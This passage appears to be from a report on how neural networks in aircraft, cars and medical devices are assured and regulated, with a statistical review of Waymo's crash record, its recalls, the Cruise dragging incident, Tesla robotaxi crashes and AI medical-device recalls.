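A separate test set gives a much better bound, because the bound doesn't depend on the network's flexibility. With n independent test examples, we can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(ln 20 / (2n)). For 10,000 examples, that is 1.2 percentage points. But the guarantee holds only if the inputs in service have the same mix as the test set, and it is far too coarse to establish the failure rates that aviation requires for its most critical functions.

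Two further objectives concern stability. Retraining with some examples replaced, or from a different random starting point, should produce much the same network, and small disturbances such as sensor noise should change the trained network's output only slightly. The developer must also test the network in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs from outside its domain, and on adversarial examples. The National Academies report that networks have not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy under adversarial attack on one established benchmark. EASA considers mathematical proof promising here, but limited so far to the area around individual inputs.

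For several of these measures, EASA leaves the applicant to define the acceptable level. This is sensible because a runway detector and a maintenance tool need different levels, but a developer can then meet the objective with a weak target unless the regulator challenges it.

The 2024 paper applies only to frozen networks, and EASA will not accept a system that keeps learning in flight. The paper covers systems that assist people or work under their supervision. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations with no human present.

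### Guidance that is not yet law

None of these objectives is binding yet. EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules in aviation in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

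The industry's own standard is also late. SAE and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main document, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The committee plans to publish supporting information and worked examples in mid-2027.

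Until then, a company that wants to certify a network in an aircraft has to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what evidence to provide. EASA advises authorities to start these discussions early. The delay matters less because many of the applications now on offer only advise people. One finalist in a competition EASA held in September helps pilots compare options but leaves the decision to them.

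### Approving changes in advance

Developers of medical devices want to retrain their products often, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. Congress changed US law in 2022 so that the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

Under the FDA's guidance, a company's plan describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that detects bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new models of scanner. The plan could require a test on 500 new scans that show bleeds, and allow release only if the retrained program detects at least as many as the current version. If the company later wanted the program to detect tumours too, it would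 need a new application, because that is a different use.

Such a plan's value depends on the test it prescribes. If the program finds 95 percent of bleeds, its score on 500 scans will vary by about 2 percentage points either way by chance. A version that is really one point worse, and so misses five more bleeds in every 500, could easily pass. If each of five updates did this, the program would be five points worse than the one the FDA had reviewed. A careful plan therefore also compares each new version with the original.

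The approach suits neural networks because it treats retraining as a normal part of the product's life and makes the company commit to a test before it knows the result. Carmakers in the United States can send retrained driving software to millions of cars without committing to a test in advance.

### A short safety case for a pedestrian detector

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building the safety case of a learned component. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

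Suppose a driverless shuttle travels at up to 25 mph. At top speed, it needs about 15 metres to stop, given a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared. The top claim is that its camera-based neural network detects pedestrians on a crossing well enough for the shuttle to stop in time.

| Stage | Claim and argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Detection at 20 metres is early enough, because the shuttle stops in 15 | Hazard analysis and brake tests | Icy roads lengthen the stop |
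| Requirements | The network may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 at that distance, because a lidar program catches most of the rest | Analysis of the whole system | The camera and lidar may miss the same people |
| Data | The pictures cover the light, weather and kinds of pedestrian on the route | Counts for each combination | Nobody may have listed people who push bicycles |
| Training | The developers chose a suitable network and avoided misleading cues | Training records and comparisons of candidates | The network may rely on the painted crossing |
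| Verification | The network meets the requirement on new data | No misses in 3,000 separate encounters | Rare kinds of pedestrian |
| Deployment | It performs the same way in the shuttle | Repeated tests on the shuttle's computer, and track tests | Dirt on the lens and later changes to the route |

Three divided by 3,000 is 1 in 1,000, so the test supports the requirement with 95 percent confidence. But if 1 percent of the pedestrians used wheelchairs, the test included only 30 of them, and by the same rule the network could miss up to 1 wheelchair user in 10. A reviewer would not notice this from the overall result alone, but could find it by following the argument from the "kinds of pedestrian" in the data stage to the test, and would then ask for more encounters with wheelchair users.

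AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the braking, the lidar and the route need separate arguments. The safety case shows a reviewer which assumptions its conclusion depends on, but it does not improve the detector.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and serious leaks later became rarer. But the industry changed its equipment, management and inspections in the same period, so nobody can say how much the safety cases contributed.

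The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which was supposed to identify this sort of danger. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated the work as paperwork and had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

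Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, has argued that safety cases have a weakness, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and are likely to overlook evidence that it isn't. She prefers hazard analysis that looks for ways the system could cause harm. A developer can do this within a safety case by recording objections and asking an independent reviewer to look for more. The column of remaining doubts is a small example.

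Some researchers have tried to calculate overall confidence in a safety argument from its parts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. Judging a safety case therefore still requires a reviewer who understands the system and is free to reject the case. Such reviewers are scarce for neural networks, and the developer usually knows far more than they do.

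### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

The evidence that a company must produce also depends on when the law asks for it.

| | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The carmaker certifies its own vehicles | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| European Union and other countries that apply UN vehicle rules | An authority approves each type of vehicle | Reports from the manufacturer, market checks, and recall or withdrawal of approval |
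| China | The industry ministry approves each model | Recalls and controls on software updates |

US carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but those standards don't test whether software can drive. Even NHTSA's 2024 automatic braking standard covers pedestrians and vehicles ahead in the same lane, with no test for a truck crossing the road. Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes involving driver assistance and automated driving. This system gets new technology onto the road quickly, but much of the evidence about the technology's dangers comes from crashes that have already hurt people.

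Under UN rules, a manufacturer must satisfy an authority first. Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires track tests, road tests and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. It limits these systems to roads whose design prevents traffic from cutting across the car's path, which would have ruled out the road at Williston. A separate regulation has covered driver assistance since 2024. UN negotiators have drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving that requires manufacturers to present a safety case.

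China tightened its rules after a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance crashed in March 2025, killing three people. The industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems can do and required them to report software updates to the authorities. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, which it proposed should take effect in 2027. The draft includes tests of the system and of how it monitors the driver. Like the UN rules, it would make the manufacturer responsible for keeping the driver attentive.

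### The European AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of "high-risk" AI to manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. It doesn't specify what accuracy is appropriate for a given product, and leaves such details largely to technical standards.

Those standards were not ready in time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, cites their delay as one reason for postponing the duties. *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, including medical devices,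 has until 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the Act puts the laws on those products in a separate list. Instead, the EU has to take the duties into account when it writes new rules for them. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to this requirement. A network in a car therefore has to meet the vehicle approval rules, and the Act will affect it only as those rules change. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to the same list as cars and aircraft.

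The 2026 regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or assisting the user do not have a safety function. Cooley says such systems are automatically exempt from the high-risk duties only if their failure would not endanger anyone. Without that condition, a provider could avoid the duties by marketing a product as a convenience, even if users relied on it for their safety, as drivers did with Autopilot.

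Products on sale before the deadline can stay on sale unchanged, but a significant design change brings them under the new duties. Providers that retrain their networks often could repeatedly have to decide whether a change is significant. Much like the FDA, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment.

### Fixed thresholds or arguments

Some engineers and regulators would rather set a performance threshold that every system must pass. UN Regulation 157 contains one for a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

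v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, it must cope with any cut-in that leaves more than about 1.2 seconds. A test laboratory can check this in an afternoon, every manufacturer faces the same requirement, and a well-written report can't make up for a failed test.

But the formula applies only to cut-ins, and nobody can write one for every situation on the road. A developer can also train a network on hundreds of variations of a published test, and passing that test is then little evidence of how the network handles other situations.

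Overall thresholds avoid this but are very hard to check. A 2022 EU regulation on driverless vehicles suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. That is a little over a third of the US rate for human drivers, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the criterion, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death, which no manufacturer can do before approval. The manufacturer has to argue from simulations, track tests and the system's design that the vehicle will meet the threshold, which becomes the top claim of a safety case.

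Supporters of safety arguments say that this is unavoidable for rare events, and that a good argument can deal with hazards no test designer thought of. Opponents can cite the Nimrod as evidence that such arguments fail. Both criticisms are valid, but regulators can use different methods for different hazards. A fixed test is better for hazards that are common and well known. One test on a track with a crossing truck would have exposed Autopilot's limits in 2016, whereas a safety case could have covered the same hazard by stating that the driver was watching the road.

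## What does the record of deployed systems show?

Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets, and the flaws in the comparison are too small to explain the difference. It isn't yet clear whether the cars also cause fewer deaths. Crash rates also leave out faults that haven't hurt anyone yet, such as driving past stopped school buses or into closed freeway lanes. Both kinds of incident continued after Waymo updated its software. For Tesla's robotaxis and AI-enabled medical devices, the public data are too limited to calculate a comparable rate.

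### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or was seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
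| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in the car being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo counts a crash whoever was at fault, and an injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

The top row is based on very few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 3. Chance could have produced a count that low even if the true average were almost 9, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval. The reduction would then be about 85 percent instead of 95, which is still very large.

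*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the analysis. It covers the first 56.7 million miles and reports 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo's own researchers led the study. Peer reviewers can check whether the method is sound, but they don't normally recount the crashes.

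### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The human crash rates start from police crash records and official estimates of the distance people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles. It excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them without a human driver.

Waymo then raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they should on those measures.

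The next adjustment accounts for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose, to invent an example, that people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, they average 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5, the average people would have with that mix. Waymo does this calculation with a fine grid of map cells instead of two areas.

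A company that counts every crash its own cars are in is measuring the rate of crashed vehicles, which is higher than the rate of crashes. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The company should compare its rate with the 3.3. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles is a crash rate, so comparing a fleet's record with it would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

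### How well the comparison holds up

Waymo chose the outcomes, the benchmark and the adjustments, and it has an interest in the result. But it takes its crash data from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and it publishes a list of the cases it counted, so other researchers can repeat the work, though they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury crash rate for human drivers would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. The reduction in injury crashes also differs by city. It is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles, so the overall figure depends partly on where Waymo drives most.

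Waymo's empty trips, which carry no one who could be hurt, can't explain much of the difference. Airbags in a Waymo open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that opened airbags fell by 95 percent. The age of the cars also explains little, although Waymo's are newer than average and have better brakes and structures. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo took part in that study too, with the insurer Swiss Re.

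A harder objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, which makes it easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver or a professional one. Waymo accepts that comparisons with such drivers would be useful, but nobody publishes how many miles sober drivers or taxi drivers cover in these cities. The average driver is a reasonable comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, since the taxis replace a mixture of drivers, but less so for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a ride with a careful friend.

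The reductions are also uneven across types of crash.

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the human benchmark. For rear-end crashes in which an airbag opened, the reduction relative to the benchmark was 41 percent. The table doesn't separate crashes in which a Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which a Waymo was hit from behind. Software can do less to prevent a Waymo from being hit from behind, though braking without an obvious reason makes such crashes more likely. Examining these 88 crashes individually could help show whether unnecessary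 braking contributed to them.

Waymo's figures exclude crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out vehicles that made no contact. If a Waymo stopped abruptly and two cars behind it collided with each other, neither Waymo's figures nor the police records would count the Waymo.

Waymo's crash rates also reflect more than the software in the car. A car can request information from a person at a remote centre when its software cannot interpret a scene with confidence, and Waymo decides where and when the cars operate.

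### Why 275 million miles settles little

By Kalra and Paddock's reasoning, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's total is almost that high. Its cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, and have since averaged more than 3 million a week. At that rate, they would have reached 275 million in July 2026.

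But those miles include fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him. Nothing suggests that Waymo's software caused either death, but both still count in a comparison with human drivers, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

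With two deaths, the distance needed rises to about 580 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average US driver would have about three deaths on average in 271.3 million miles, and it would have two or fewer 42 percent of the time. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that driverless cars have covered too little distance to support claims about deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, for the same reason.

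The national death rate is a poor comparison for Waymo's figures because it includes rural highways, where driving is deadlier per mile, and icy roads. Waymo's figures come from city streets in places that get hardly any snow.

Waymo also pools miles from many versions of its software. One release that it later recalled was in wide use for about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025, when the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. Even if nobody had died in those 15 million miles, the upper bound on that release's death rate would have been 20 per 100 million miles, or 18 times the human rate. Injury crashes are more useful for judging a single release because they are more common. Human drivers would have had about 57 over that distance and Waymo, at its average rate, about 10, so a release with the human rate would have been noticeably worse than Waymo's average.

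### The school buses

That release had a fault that crash rates could not have revealed. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping or slowing for stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then driving on too early. US drivers generally have to stop and wait for such buses because children may be crossing.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature to stop them blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car to clear the path. Both features were sensible, but the fault came from their interaction. Waymo uses neural networks for prediction, but the filing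 does not mention one, so the fault can't be attributed to one.

In Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped, then steered around the front of a school bus and passed its stop arm while students were getting off. The incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October. By then, Waymo's engineers were already looking into a rise in such events. They installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

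By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, according to an email from the regulator to Waymo (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Texas officials wanted the cars off the road around the start and end of the school day. Waymo declined, saying its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By late January the district had counted 23 incidents, and its spokesman told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the software recall.

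One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly for a bus, the first vehicle to do so, and sent a query to the remote centre about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. A software change that dealt only with the cars' tendency to avoid blocking buses would not have prevented this, because the car was acting on the employee's wrong answer.

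In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's fix had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. This is weaker evidence that the fix failed than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the query came almost a year after the fix. If NHTSA's count runs through most of that year, even a fix that cut the rate per mile by three quarters would leave most of the incidents after the installation, because the cars had driven so much further in that period.

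Waymo points out that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But a citation requires somebody to record the car and the police to act, so incidents may have gone uncited. More useful evidence would be the number of stopped school buses the cars met before and after the fix, and the share they passed. Waymo could probably get both figures from its cars' sensors.

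### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads, and again does not mention a neural network.

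According to Waymo, the car recognised the danger but responded too weakly, so a better camera or a better-trained detector might not have helped. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with software dating back to March 2022. Waymo's cars had therefore driven with this weakness for four years before a flood exposed it, in a part of the country where they had only recently started to operate.

Waymo had no software fix ready, so it reduced the cars' operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. In its May reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA lists the remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to file an amended report. Restricting where the cars go is a legitimate repair and is quicker than retraining or rewriting the software. But it depends on accurate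 flood forecasts, and it doesn't change how the cars behave when they reach floodwater.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones lasted longer. The first two rows of this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last row comes from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | How Waymo responded |
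|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Restricted freeway driving, then gave the cars better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software on all cars by 29 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Entered closed lanes 11 more times | Stopped freeway trips in every city |

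Waymo said the spring incidents happened because its cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, but the autumn incidents still followed. On 10 November a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on another Bay Area freeway. California barred the company from the state's freeways the next day, citing an imminent hazard (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries.

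That is true, and it is why none of these 24 events affects the crash rates, which also exclude freeways. But road workers were present in some of those lanes, and 24 entries without a collision is a short record. By the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials, that record is compatible with a collision in as many as one entry in eight.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same row of cones one after another until somebody intervenes, whereas if a human driver misreads it, the next may well get it right. The usual formulas for judging a fleet's record assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. That assumption can be badly wrong for a fleet of identical cars, because a single unusual site could cause several crashes in an evening.

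In late November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because of the problem with closed lanes, and the remedy for now is the halt to freeway driving. It issued a second recall the same day because the cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on a fix for the second problem.

### Cruise and the woman under the car

The best-known failure of a driverless car involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran taxis in San Francisco with a much smaller fleet than Waymo's. In September 2023, Cruise reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers.

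On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was supposed to pull out of traffic after a minor side collision. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software neither classified nor tracked her. Few people could have avoided the first impact, but Exponent concluded that any attentive driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on.

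Pulling over was meant as a safety response, but it made her injuries worse. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put in such cases. Cruise estimated in its filing that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles. Failures that rare have little effect on an average over a million miles, so the average can look good despite them.

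Cruise's first written report to NHTSA about the crash did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024. Waymo's safety statistics rely on the same kind of report. Nobody has found similar omissions in its reports, but the reporting system depends on companies describing their own crashes honestly.

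### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. At first an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA. Electrek estimated from a chart in Tesla's investor material that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that US drivers have a minor collision about every 229,000 miles, so Electrek concluded that the robotaxis crashed roughly four times as often.

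Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. With 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 34,000 miles to one in 105,000. But differences in what counts as a crash might explain much of the gap, since companies have to report even slight contacts. In 41 percent of the vehicle crashes that Waymo reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Tesla also withheld the descriptions of its crashes as confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether a car had hit something or had been standing still when another driver backed into it.

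The early figures are even less useful for judging serious injuries. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, 800,000 miles would produce 0.17 serious-injury crashes, so having none over that distance would be almost no evidence of safety. The employee in the passenger seat may also have prevented crashes that the software would have caused, though Tesla has since begun carrying passengers without one. The early record does not support a claim that the cars are safer than human drivers, and it gives some reason to doubt it. A better answer needs the mileage in each city and enough detail to sort the crashes by severity, both of which Waymo already publishes.

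### Recalls of medical devices

Medicine has no equivalent of crashes per mile, and the closest record of failures is the FDA's list of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) matched that list with 950 AI-enabled devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6 percent. Roughly 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 recalls.

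Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial. The FDA authorises most devices of this kind by comparing them with an earlier product, which doesn't usually require a trial. Lee and colleagues suggest that this lets through problems that a trial would have caught. The early timing of the recalls fits that explanation, but it could also be because hospitals notice faults soon after they start using a new device.

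A recall also doesn't necessarily mean that the learned part of a device failed. A scanner with a neural network in it may be recalled for a faulty cable or an ordinary programming mistake, and that recall would appear in the same count. Recalls don't measure harm either, since a company may correct a fault before it affects any patient.

The bigger gap in the record is the errors that are never reported. A car crash leaves damage that somebody has to explain, but if a program misses a small bleed on a brain scan, the radiologist may catch it, or the patient may get worse and the doctors may blame the illness. To produce rates like Waymo's, a hospital would have to log every scan the program read and then find out, weeks later, what each patient had.
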